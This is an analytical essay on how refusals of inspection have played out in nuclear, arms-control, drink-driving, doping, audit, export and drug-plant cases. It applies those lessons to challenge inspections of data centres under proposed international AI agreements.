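Syria's new government opened all the sites to inspectors. Excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered cooling infrastructure consistent with a nuclear reactor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The U.N. agency linked one of three related sites to uranium conversion or fuel-making and another to planned reprocessing, the step that separates plutonium from used fuel. The third had been used to store construction material.

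In July 2026 Syria also reported a site that the agency had not known about. Grossi said inspectors had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium inside (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). The inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear* (2026). On 9 September the Board unanimously ended its 2011 finding, the same day it reported Iran to the Security Council.

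Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* says the agency's 2026 report still called the building "very likely" a reactor. That wording now looks cautious, since little else would need both the cooling system and tonnes of fuel rods. The reactor's purpose is harder to establish. Grossi said its design was very efficient for making weapons material but that intentions "cannot be judged". The agency also has not said publicly where the uranium came from. Farrey (2026) asked it to fill that gap in *Syria*, a British statement to the Board.

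The hidden fuel also makes it harder to draw a lesson from Syria's refusal. Even if Syria had opened the three sites in 2008, inspectors might not have found the uranium, because nobody had asked to see the place where it eventually turned up. But they would probably have learned that the building had a fuel supply and a planned reprocessing plant, which was the point in dispute.

### A ship and a set of tunnels

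In July 1993 the United States told China it had intelligence that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship bound for the Persian Gulf, was carrying ingredients for mustard gas and nerve agents to Iran. China denied it and would not let American forces search the ship at sea. The ship waited in international waters for about three weeks while the two governments argued over where it could dock and who could search it. Saudi officials, with American experts advising them, searched the cargo at the port of Dammam and found none of the alleged ingredients. The United States accepted the result but declined to apologize, saying it had acted in good faith on its intelligence.

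China did not breach any access obligation by refusing, because a ship on the high seas is normally under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force. China also had an obvious reason to resist that had nothing to do with chemicals, since few large states would let a rival's navy search their merchant ships on the strength of an accusation. American officials had been very confident of their information, but their confidence was no guide to what the search would find.

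The tunnels at Kumchang-ri caused a longer dispute. In August 1998 the press reported that American intelligence suspected North Korea of building a reactor or reprocessing plant under a mountain there, which would have broken the 1994 Agreed Framework. North Korea denied it and asked for $300 million to allow a visit. In March 1999 it agreed to admit Americans, around the time the United States promised more food aid and help with growing potatoes, and a team visited the site that May.

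The team found a large, unfinished and mostly empty tunnel complex. The State Department concluded that the layout did not suit a plutonium-producing reactor and was poorly designed for reprocessing, though North Korea could have adapted the tunnels with substantial changes. It could not say what they were for. A second visit in May 2000 found nothing new.

North Korea had almost certainly made a false declaration in 1992. But a government that has cheated elsewhere may still have nothing to hide at a particular site, and it may refuse an inspection because it can sell access. By holding out for nine months, North Korea obtained a visit on its own terms and some help with its food shortage. If the tunnels had contained a reactor, it would have had the same reason to bargain and an extra reason to stall, so its demand for payment was weak evidence either way.

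### Russia's halt to New START inspections

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Satellite images can show missile silos but not how many warheads a missile carries, so inspectors chose a missile at a base and checked its warheads against the number its owner had declared.

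The two governments suspended the visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia withdrew all its sites from inspection. It argued that Western sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, so renewed inspections would give the Americans an advantage. Washington denied that anything prevented Russian inspectors from coming.

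In a report to Congress in January 2023, the State Department found Russia noncompliant with its duty to allow inspections and faulted it for failing to meet in the commission that the treaty provided for such disputes. Without inspections, the department said, it could not determine that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads throughout 2022. It called this a serious concern but did not find Russia noncompliant with the limit, and it judged that Russia had not gone significantly over.

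The concern was well founded, because Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, gave 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. An extra warhead on each of two missiles would have put Russia over. But exceeding the limit by one warhead would have had no military importance, and the United States had other ways to notice a large build-up.

In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to keep to its limits. He complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect such bases. Iran later made a similar argument about targeting, but Russia's bases were well known and it had let American inspectors visit them for years. Russia may also have wanted to put pressure on Washington over the war. Either motive would have been enough for Russia to refuse inspections even if it was complying with the treaty.

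Inspections did not resume before the treaty's term ended in February 2026. The case belongs in the table as an access breach, with any underlying violation unknown, because the State Department did not claim cheating on warheads.

### Whether delay could have emptied the sites

Iran said its changes to the Kalaye premises in 2003 were meant to turn a storeroom into a testing laboratory. The agency warned that the work might reduce the accuracy of its samples and its ability to check what Iran had done there. The particles survived, but whatever equipment had stood in the rooms was gone, and the agency relied on Iran's account for much of the history.

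The same thing happened on a larger scale at Turquzabad. The agency estimated that the store had held its nuclear material or equipment until 2018, and inspectors arrived in 2019. They could show from particles that uranium had been there, but they could not show where the contents had gone. In Syria, the bombed building's debris was gone before the first visit, but parts of the cooling system stayed buried at the site for 19 years.

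Uranium particles and heavy concrete are unusually hard to remove, but papers, computers and portable machines are easier to take away. A late inspection therefore tends to confirm that something happened without showing how much or who ordered it. Finding nothing after a delay is also usually weaker evidence than finding something.

The two empty searches hold up fairly well against this objection. American ships and aircraft had followed the *Yinhe*, so its crew would have had trouble throwing containers overboard unseen. The intelligence may have described a real order that never went aboard, but then the ship was still carrying nothing illicit. At Kumchang-ri, North Korea had nine months to remove machinery, but it could not easily have changed the size and shape of chambers cut into rock. The State Department relied on that layout to rule out a reactor, but it could not rule out smaller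 equipment that workers might have carried away.

### Why the table gives no reliable rate

Three of the five resolved disputes in the table involved a hidden violation, but this does not show that 60 percent of all refusals do.

Inspectors and governments usually choose sites they already suspect. They asked about Kalaye because of public reports of enrichment, and about Dair Alzour because Israel had bombed it. Many such sites would have been hiding something whether or not the owner refused an inspection. A fair test would also include suspected sites whose owners allowed one, and the table has none.

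A list of refused inspections can't show whether refusal is a sign of a violation unless it is compared with inspections that owners allowed. Suppose inspectors ask to enter 40 suspected sites, and 20 owners refuse while 20 agree. If 12 sites in each group hide a violation, refusal is no evidence of one, even though 60 percent of the refused sites hide something. If 12 of the refused sites but only two of the others hide a violation, refusal is a serious warning.

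Unresolved cases distort the record further. A compliant state that keeps refusing inspection may remain under suspicion indefinitely because nobody can clear it. Confessions, defectors and changes of government probably expose violations more often than they prove compliance. Suppose 30 refusals are split evenly between violators and compliant parties, and outsiders eventually learn the truth about ten of the violators but only five of the others. Violators would then make up two thirds of the known cases but only half of all refusals.

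The error can also run the other way. It took a bombing raid, a civil war and a new government to settle the Syrian case, and questions about the two sites that North Korea closed to inspectors in 1993 are still unanswered. Some violators must have refused inspection and never been identified. Nobody knows which group of missing cases is larger, so there is no simple correction.

Famous cases are also overrepresented, because historians and journalists write about refusals that led to wars, sanctions or embarrassing reversals. They rarely record a late visa or a locked storeroom that a manager opened the next morning, although such small incidents probably make up most of the obstruction inspectors meet. Iran also appears in the table twice, and two refusals by one government about related work are not independent evidence of how governments in general behave. If each of Iraq's blocked inspections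 had its own row, the result would depend on that one country.

The cases support a weaker conclusion. Parties that refused access to a site already under suspicion have hidden a violation often enough, as in the three examples, that inspectors should keep investigating after a refusal. But parties with nothing at the site have also refused often enough, as with the *Yinhe*, that the refusal should not settle the matter.

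The length of the delay does not distinguish parties that were hiding something from those that were not. Iran held out for six months over the samples at Kalaye and up to eight months over the sites in 2020, while North Korea held out for nine months over empty tunnels. How a party responds to a reasonable substitute may be more revealing. China accepted a search in a third country within weeks, whereas Syria refused managed access for years. But this compares only two cases, and Iran eventually allowed the samples that exposed it.

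## What happens where refusal already has a fixed penalty

Fixed penalties for refusing an inspection are rare in arms control but common elsewhere. In theory, a violator admits inspectors only if it expects a worse penalty from refusing than from being inspected. The table compares the penalty for refusing with the penalty for the violation itself in five fields.

| Field | Penalty for refusing | Penalty for being caught | Result |
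|---|---|---|---|
| Drink-driving, New Hampshire | Six-month licence suspension | At least nine months' suspension, plus a fine | 75% refused in early 2026 |
| Sport | Four-year ban | Four-year ban if the doping was intentional | Few athletes refuse openly |
| Audits of Chinese companies | US ban on trading the companies' shares | Fines and bans for the auditors | Full access in 2022, after more than a decade without it |
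| US export checks | Trade restrictions on the firm, in two steps | Trade restrictions and fines | China let checks resume, Russia did not |
| Drug plants supplying the US | Drugs count as adulterated | Drugs count as adulterated | Hard to measure |

### Breath tests

Every American state has an implied-consent law, which treats drivers as having agreed in advance to an alcohol test if the police suspect them of driving drunk. Drivers can still refuse, but nearly every state then suspends their licence, whether or not a court later convicts them.

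*Breath Test Refusal Rates in the United States* (Namuswe, Coleman and Berning, 2014) reports 2011 refusal rates for 34 jurisdictions. The average was 24 percent, but the rate was 1 percent in Puerto Rico, 4 percent in California and 72 percent in New Hampshire.

In New Hampshire, a driver who refuses a test for impaired driving loses their licence for six months, while a first conviction brings a suspension of at least nine months and a $500 fine. Between 1 January and 11 March 2026, 494 of the 658 drivers arrested there for impaired driving refused the test, according to the City of Rochester (2026). The state then raised the suspension for refusal to nine months, starting in January 2027, as NHPR's *Refusing a breathalyzer test in NH will bring a longer license suspension* (2026) reported. The governor had originally wanted a year. The new suspension matches the minimum for a first conviction,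 but a conviction also brings the fine and a criminal record, so a driver who expects to fail the test will still have some reason to refuse it.

The federal traffic-safety agency, NHTSA, advises that refusal rates appear to be lower in states where refusing a breath test carries a heavier penalty than failing one. It bases this on *Breath Test Refusals in DWI Enforcement* (Zwicker, Hedlund and Northrup, 2005), a study of state laws and refusal rates. The study's evidence is weaker than the advice suggests. States that made refusal a crime had an average refusal rate of 17.6 percent, against 26 percent elsewhere, but only eight states had such a law and the difference could easily have arisen by chance. States that barred suspended drivers from all driving, even to work, also had a lower average rate than states that granted work permits, 23 percent against 28 percent, but that difference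 was not statistically significant either.

The study also tracked refusal rates from 1996 to 2001. They rose significantly in seven states, none of which made refusal a crime, and fell significantly in eight, two of which did. Strict suspensions were about as common in the states where rates rose as in those where they fell, so they probably don't explain the changes.

Interviews with police, prosecutors and defence lawyers in five states showed that almost any arrested driver in Florida, Louisiana and Oklahoma did better by refusing the test, while first-time offenders in Connecticut and Maryland usually did better by taking it. In 2001, between 37 and 46 percent of arrested drivers refused in the first three states, compared with 19 and 29 percent in the other two. The theory predicts this pattern, but five states are too few to rule out other explanations.

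Three quarters of the drivers who refused the test in Connecticut were first-time offenders, who would have faced a lighter suspension and the same criminal penalty if they had taken it and failed. The people interviewed said many of these drivers did not understand this. A fixed penalty can't influence somebody who doesn't know about it or is too drunk to weigh it. Governments have lawyers and more time, so ignorance should matter less in a dispute over a treaty.

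Letting a court treat a refusal as evidence may also discourage people from refusing. When Zwicker and colleagues reviewed the laws, Rhode Island and Massachusetts were the only states that kept refusals out of both civil and criminal trials. Their refusal rates were 85 and 47 percent, two of the three highest in the country. But New Hampshire's rate was 82 percent without such a rule, so its light suspension was apparently enough by itself to make refusal common.

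Florida may soon provide a better test. A first refusal there used to bring only a suspension, but since October 2025 it has also been a misdemeanour. FOX 35 Orlando's *Tiger Woods denied a urine test after rollover crash* (2026) confirms that the governor approved the change. Any comparison will require counting refusals the same way before and after the law. Federal figures show Florida's refusal rate rising from 40 percent in 2005 to 82 percent in 2011, but state figures quoted by a law firm in *DUI Refusal in Tampa, FL* put refusals at about 35 percent of drink-driving citations in 2022. The jump to 82 percent probably reflects incomplete records of who took the test, and Namuswe and colleagues warn against comparing states because of problems like this.

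It is unclear how much drivers gain by refusing. In a study of five local areas, NHTSA found no clear relationship between refusing and escaping conviction, and drivers who refused and were convicted received heavier penalties. *Implied-consent laws* (2009), a review of the wider literature, found strong evidence that refusals hinder arrests, prosecutions and sentencing. The review is broader, but the local results suggest that prosecutors can sometimes win with an officer's testimony alone.

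Police in many states can also ask a judge for a warrant to take blood by force. In the part of Louisiana where a judge issued such warrants, they reportedly eliminated the problem of refusals when police used them. An inspector facing a government has no equivalent and so must rely more on the penalty to deter refusal.

### Refusing a sample in sport

Under the World Anti-Doping Code, which governs most international sport, an athlete who refuses or evades a test normally receives a four-year ban, the same as for intentional doping. A doper therefore gains little by openly refusing. Accidental doping usually brings a ban of two years or less, so an athlete who fears a contaminated supplement is better off giving the sample. The Code allows a shorter ban for refusing in exceptional circumstances.

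Giving a urine sample also places little burden on a compliant athlete, because it reveals few valuable secrets. Since refusing and failing the test carry equal penalties, and there is little else to protect, even a doper should usually give the sample and hope to pass. Open refusals are rare compared with the more than 200,000 samples that laboratories analyse each year.

Compliance, however, is weaker evidence of innocence than it seems, because many dopers have expected to pass. The cyclist Lance Armstrong gave samples throughout his career and admitted in 2013 that he had doped during all seven of his Tour de France victories. The Code has a separate rule for athletes whom testers cannot find. Leading athletes must say where they will be for one hour each day. Three missed tests or failures to file this information within 12 months bring a two-year ban, which a tribunal can reduce to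 one year if the athlete was less at fault. Nobody has to prove that the athlete was avoiding a test. The American sprinter Christian Coleman, then world champion at 100 metres, missed the Tokyo Olympics under this rule without ever having failed a test. The rule is harsh on careless athletes, but it also lets a doper miss two tests in a year without penalty, and the penalty for missing a third is lighter than for an open refusal.

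Athletes sometimes refuse because they distrust the testers. In September 2018 the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang gave blood at his home, then questioned the testers' credentials, and a guard broke open the container holding his blood with a hammer. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears appeals in doping cases, eventually banned him for four years and three months. The court found that he could have objected while leaving the sample intact. This is a sensible rule for blood, because a laboratory can keep a sealed bottle unopened until a tribunal has heard the complaint. It would also work for copied computer records if a neutral party held them, but not for a visit to a secret building, because the inspectors would see what is inside before anyone ruled on the objection.

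The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) was much more flexible when a national authority refused. In September 2018 it readmitted Russia's anti-doping agency on condition that Russia hand over data from its Moscow laboratory by the end of the year. The data could show which Russian athletes had doped during years of state-assisted cheating. A WADA team arrived in December, but the Russians said its equipment lacked certification under Russian law, and it left without the data. The team retrieved the data in January, after the deadline, and WADA's executive committee decided not to punish the delay.

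Investigators later found that someone had deleted and altered data, some of it in the weeks around the missed deadline. The agency then imposed four years of penalties, which the Court of Arbitration for Sport cut to two. An athlete who delayed testers in this way would have immediately risked a four-year ban. The committee gave up the main advantage of a fixed deadline by excusing the delay before it knew what had happened to the data.

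### China's audit reversal

The closest case to a state reversing its refusal under a fixed penalty concerns company audits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade, China would not let it inspect audits of Chinese companies, according to Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022). Chinese law required companies to keep business records in China and restricted foreign access for reasons of state secrecy and national security, according to The Accountant.

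The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 requires the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, to determine each year whether a foreign government is blocking its inspections of audit firms. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, companies whose auditors cannot be inspected must first make extra disclosures in their annual reports. The Act originally required the SEC to ban trading in their shares after three consecutive years of obstruction, but Congress shortened this to two years in late December 2022.

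The PCAOB made its first determination against China in 2021. If nothing had changed, more than 200 China-based companies would have faced removal from US exchanges, according to Greenberg Traurig's *PCAOB Announces Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Public Accounting Firms* (2022).

China began to give way before the first ban could take effect. In April 2022 its securities regulator started passing on documents that the PCAOB had requested for investigations, and on 26 August the two sides signed an agreement on inspections. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists the three conditions the board had demanded. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, its staff would see complete working papers and keep what they needed, and they could question everyone involved in the audits.

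The PCAOB then tested the promise by deliberately choosing the kinds of audits that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms. China delivered two large batches of documents on time and redacted nothing. On 15 December the board withdrew its finding, and the count towards a trading ban restarted from zero.

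The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said the access was possible only because of the leverage the law had created (PCAOB (2022)). She had reason to praise a law that strengthened her agency, but the timing supports her claim. The same request had failed for years, and China granted it within two years of the law, as a ban approached.

China's weak economy in 2022 and its companies' need for foreign capital probably also helped. When the SEC named the first companies at risk that March, Chinese shares fell sharply, and senior officials in Beijing responded by promising progress in the talks. The law partly caused this, but a government with a booming economy might have accepted the loss.

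China also had fewer secrets to protect by the time it signed, so it risked less by admitting inspectors. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure limited what future inspections could reach, although the PCAOB could still ask about audits from the years they were listed.

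Above all, China had much less to lose from letting inspectors in than from the ban. The inspectors were looking for poor auditing, and any penalty would fall mostly on accountants. In July 2025, for example, the PCAOB permanently barred a Hong Kong audit firm and its only partner and fined them $75,000 over work for the coffee chain Luckin and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). A government hiding a nuclear weapon programme would lose far more by opening its records, and the threat of delisting might not persuade it to do so.

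When China allowed inspections after its long refusal, the PCAOB found numerous possible deficiencies, but of the kind and number that it usually finds when it first inspects firms in a country. The sample was small, eight audits by two large firms. It still suggests that China's refusal had more to do with secrecy and sovereignty than with unusually bad auditing, so investors who took the refusal as proof of fraud across the market would probably have been wrong.

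Access has lasted, though with some suspicion. *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the SEC's chair wanted new PCAOB board members to look into whether China was gaming the agreement. That October, the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior Chinese officials in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The American side said it had not lowered its standards and that continued full access was the key to cooperation (Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*, 2026).

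If the suspicions prove correct, the law allows the PCAOB to issue a new determination at any time. But a trading ban is a very large penalty for a few missing papers, so the board may hesitate to begin the process over a minor restriction. China could exploit that hesitation by restricting access a little at a time.

### Export checks in China and Russia

The United States also used a fixed timetable against governments that blocked its export inspectors. American officials conduct end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers of sensitive technology to confirm that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. These checks need the local government's cooperation, and China had delayed many of them for long periods.

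On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that if a foreign government prevented a check on a firm for 60 days after the request, the department would begin moving the firm onto its Unverified List, which makes it harder for Americans to sell to the firm. After another 60 days without a check, the department would begin moving the firm to the Entity List. A firm on that list needs a licence to receive American goods, which the US government often refuses. Firms caught diverting goods can end up on the same list, so the penalty for a long refusal can be about as severe as the penalty for being caught.

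The department put 31 Chinese organizations on the Unverified List the same day. China then allowed checks, and by mid-December the department had taken about two dozen Chinese firms off the list. It removed another 27 in August 2023. Russia continued to prevent checks, and in December 2022 the department moved nine Russian firms to the Entity List.

The United States had already cut Russia off from most advanced technology after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so moving a few more firms to a stricter list changed very little. Chinese firms, by contrast, still depended on American equipment and chips. The pandemic may also explain part of the difference, since China was lifting its travel and quarantine rules around the time of the later checks. But most of those rules were still in place that autumn, so lifting them can't explain how quickly the first checks went ahead.

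Both this policy and the audit law penalize companies for a decision their government makes. This is unfair to a firm that would gladly admit inspectors but cannot clear itself alone. But it may be effective, because firms that stand to lose business have a strong reason to press their government to admit inspectors. It also avoids the difficulty of punishing a government directly.

### Inspections of drug plants

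A 2012 US law applies a similar rule to individual factories. If a factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or refuses to let inspectors in, the law treats the drugs made there as adulterated. Selling them in the United States is then illegal, and the FDA can stop them at the border. Drugs from a factory that fails manufacturing standards get the same label, so a factory that would fail an inspection can't avoid the label by refusing one.

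The FDA's published guidance gives examples of delay, such as rejecting a proposed inspection date without a good reason or leaving inspectors in a conference room without the documents they need. A plant may have a reasonable explanation, such as the time inspectors need to put on protective clothing before entering a sterile area. This guidance is more useful than a simple deadline, because a plant can admit inspectors on time and still waste their first day.

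The penalty's effect is hard to measure. Plants that openly refuse inspection are only a small part of the problem. For years, the FDA gave foreign plants weeks of notice before most visits, which let them clean up without refusing an inspection. In May 2025, the agency said it would make more unannounced inspections abroad.

A plant can also admit inspectors and destroy evidence while they are there. In November 2022, FDA inspectors at an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant in India found a truck full of bags of shredded documents and learned that an employee had poured acid over other records. A penalty for refusing entry may encourage violators to conceal evidence this way. The 2012 law can treat this as limiting the inspection, but only if inspectors notice it.

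The Intas case also showed that enforcement can cause drug shortages. The plant had supplied a large share of the market for cisplatin, a common cancer drug, and American hospitals ran short when it stopped production. The FDA sometimes exempts drugs in short supply from its import bans. This helps patients, but it means that a manufacturer of a scarce drug has less reason to fear the penalty than one whose product is easy to replace.

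### When fixed penalties work

The penalties that worked best withheld something the refusing party wanted and the punisher controlled. Chinese companies wanted American investors and technology, and athletes want to compete. The United States could close its own stock market to Chinese companies and withhold its own exports without the agreement of Russia or any other country.

The penalties still required official decisions, since the PCAOB has to determine each year whether it has access and an American committee votes before a firm goes on the Entity List. But Congress did not have to vote again to punish China, and no ally of China sat on the PCAOB or the committee. China could therefore expect to be penalized for refusing unless the Americans changed their minds.

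The UN Security Council is less able than the United States to penalize refusal. It has no market or technology of its own to withhold, so its sanctions depend on what member states do at their borders. Any permanent member can block a new penalty, so few observers expected the Council to act on Iran in 2026. The American rules also offered relief in return for access, whereas Saddam Hussein did not expect access to bring relief from the sanctions on Iraq. The PCAOB withdrew its finding and the Commerce Department took firms off its list after inspections took place.

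The loss from refusing must also be larger than anything the inspected party could lose by complying. New Hampshire's penalty is too small for many drunk drivers, although the state has complete control over their licences. In the case of China's audit reversal, the loss was easily large enough.

The country imposing a penalty also needs to be able to bear its effects. American investors owned shares in the Chinese companies that faced delisting, and American firms lose sales when a customer goes on the Entity List. The audit law's three-year wait spread out this cost and gave China time to reconsider. The wait did little harm because auditors must keep their working papers for years, but other evidence can disappear much sooner.

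These examples may make fixed penalties look more effective than they are. Governments tend to write such rules where they already have power over the people they want to inspect, and that power might have secured access without a fixed rule. The audit case is the best evidence that the rule itself matters. The United States controlled its stock exchanges throughout the decade in which China refused inspections, but it did not commit to barring companies whose auditors it could not inspect until 2020.

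## Rules on refusal for an AI agreement

An AI agreement would leave less time to respond to a refusal than a nuclear or financial one, because a data centre needs only minutes to erase the record of what its chips computed. Uranium particles survived months of building work at the Kalaye workshop, and Chinese auditors still had their working papers when American inspectors finally arrived.

### What disappears during a delay

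An inspector at a suspected data centre wants to know whether it holds a large number of AI chips and what those chips have been doing. Delaying the inspection does little to hide the chips, because racks, cooling equipment and power lines are bulky, and a watcher at the gate would probably notice lorries removing them. But the evidence of what the chips did consists of files, such as job logs, training data and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). During a delay, staff can delete these files or send them elsewhere without leaving the building.

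Even a large model takes up little storage space. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the American institute RAND, gives a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive, which could hold 14 copies of that model.

Operators may also lawfully delete evidence before anyone asks for it. To check a data centre's declarations, inspectors may need to rerun part of the work with the original training data or users' prompts, which can include medical records or state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could keep such data for a short period, "perhaps days". They estimate that storing usage data would add about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running a model, so the reason for a short period is privacy. But if a dispute over access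 outlasted the storage period, inspectors could infer little from the missing files.

The forbidden activity can also continue while inspectors wait outside. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. They calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach this limit, measuring cluster size in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. The last column of the table follows from their figures.

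| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach the limit | Progress in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | more than eight full runs |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 86% of a run |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 9% of a run |
| 100 | 117 days | 1% of a run |

A one-day delay can therefore give a large cluster enough time to finish a prohibited training run. Scher and colleagues deliberately set a low limit, and developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. A single prohibited run would therefore not necessarily produce a dangerous model, but the cluster could start another run the next day.

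Some evidence would survive. Engineers remember what they built, and Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programmes could provide some assurance with little preparation. Operators could also give inspectors a cryptographic hash of each important file, a short code that no longer matches the file if anyone alters it. A hash cannot restore a deleted file, but it would let inspectors detect a doctored one. Power sensors and devices that record traffic between chips could also supply evidence, though a determined state could probably defeat them until the technology improves.

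A compliant operator has a good reason to refuse a broad request for model weights and training code, because the inspectors may come from a country whose companies could use them immediately if they were stolen. Refusing a narrow test that protects the files would be much stronger evidence of a violation.

### How the draft treaty orders an inspection

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found challenge inspections in six of them. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, wrote their proposal as a full treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

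Article X of the draft lets any party request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, based on credible information about dangerous AI activities. The Council must approve the request by consensus. The state then has 24 hours to grant access. During that time, other parties may watch the site, and their officials may inspect people and vehicles leaving it. No party has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

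Scher and colleagues model the inspection procedure in their draft agreement on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its voting rule. An inspection under the convention goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it, whereas the draft requires every Council member to agree before one can start and lets an accused member vote. The United States or China could therefore block a request to inspect its own territory, so neither would ever have to refuse an inspection.

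The 24 hours also start only when the Council calls for an inspection, and the draft sets no deadline for that decision. If the accusing party first uses the ordinary dispute procedure, the accused party has five days to explain itself. The accusing party can go straight to the Council, but the accused may still learn of the suspicion before anyone is watching the site. Iran had emptied Lashkar Ab'ad by the time the IAEA asked to visit in 2003.

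Watching the gates would not stop anyone from deleting files or sending them over a network. Monitors could also record the site's power use and the volume of data leaving it. These measurements would not show what the data contained, but a sudden large transfer after the call for an inspection would need an explanation.

The inspected party must also approve the inspectors, so it could delay a visit by objecting to one person after another. To prevent this, the draft treaty's expert agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would help keep lists of approved inspectors. The lists would need to be long enough that a party could not plausibly claim every inspector was unsuitable.

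The limit of 20 inspections protects states from harassment, but it may be too low if violators use small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to locate facilities holding just 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. Intelligence agencies should be able to find more. But as smaller clusters come to matter, a larger number of ordinary buildings could hide one.

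*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic and surprise inspections as possible today but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously.

### What a refusal would mean under the draft

The draft has no clause on what happens if a state refuses to admit inspectors. Refusal would breach Article X, which requires the state to grant access. Any further consequences would depend on two other articles.

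Article XI lets the Council act if it "determines there was a violation of the Agreement". A breach of any article counts, so refusing an inspection could be enough by itself. The Council could then require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". But the draft requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions, which probably include finding a violation. If so, the Council could not find the United States or China in violation without that country's own vote.

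The protective actions in Article XII include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. A party may use them as a last resort if there is "credible evidence" that a state is pursuing superintelligence in violation of one of six listed articles. Article X is not on the list, so refusing an inspection cannot by itself justify these actions. A refusal could still count as evidence that the state is violating one of the listed articles, for example by training a forbidden model.

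Article II makes this evidence easier to assemble by presuming that unauthorized AI development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. An accuser would need credible evidence of the training, but would not have to show what the state wanted the model for.

A party can attack on its own judgment of the evidence, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. A government that already distrusted its rival could decide that a satellite picture and a refused inspection were enough. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the air strikes that followed Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in 1998. They use precedents to show that a measure is feasible, not that it works. This one should worry treaty drafters, because Iraq had few if any banned weapons left at the time of the strikes. The treaty should state that a refusal alone is not credible evidence of forbidden training.

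The draft has a gentler response for declared clusters. Under Article VII, if the technical body decides that its methods cannot give sufficient assurance that chips are not doing forbidden work, the operator must switch them off. Inspectors or approved devices then check that they stay off. An operator that shut out the monitors would almost certainly have to switch off its chips under this rule, even without a finding that it had violated the agreement. Article IV similarly lets the technical body deny permission for a training run if its staff cannot see enough of the data.

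Under these rules, doubt counts against the party that controls the evidence, much as it did under Article 19 in the North Korean case. But any Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and a rule for declared clusters does not help inspectors enter a secret one.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. This depends on the operator's cooperation, and a state that refuses inspectors also controls the switch. They analyse only technical feasibility, not law or sovereignty.

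### Responding to an ambiguous finding

Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, "as in nuclear non-proliferation", or define the refusal as a procedural violation. The nuclear comparison is too strong, because the IAEA Board did not presume in 1993 that North Korea had diverted plutonium.

Their advice on ambiguous findings is more useful. They propose a series of increasingly severe responses. Inspectors would first ask for clarification. If the answer did not settle the matter, they could check more chips or interview more employees at the suspicious site. The prospect of extra scrutiny also gives operators a reason to keep good records.

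More intrusive checks could follow. If a computer test normally shows inspectors only whether a training run complied, the two sides could agree to let it reveal more. They could also let people examine the operator's declarations directly, starting with the operator's own employees and eventually letting inspectors read the code. This applies managed access to software, and it exposes more secrets only when earlier checks have failed to settle the question.

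In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the party turn off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. This precautionary pause would show that the declared clusters were not violating the agreement at that moment, but it would provide no information about hidden clusters or about what the declared ones did the week before. It could also be expensive.

The last option is a partial penalty, or a penalty imposed with some probability, meant to deter a party from splitting one large violation into many small, ambiguous incidents. Suppose the violator gains 10 from each incident, and the penalty for a proven violation is 100. If inspectors can never prove any incident, the violator keeps gaining 10. If every unexplained incident carries a penalty of 15, the violator loses 5 each time. But this would also penalize a compliant operator who was careless, so the penalty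 should apply only where better records or earlier access could have resolved the doubt.

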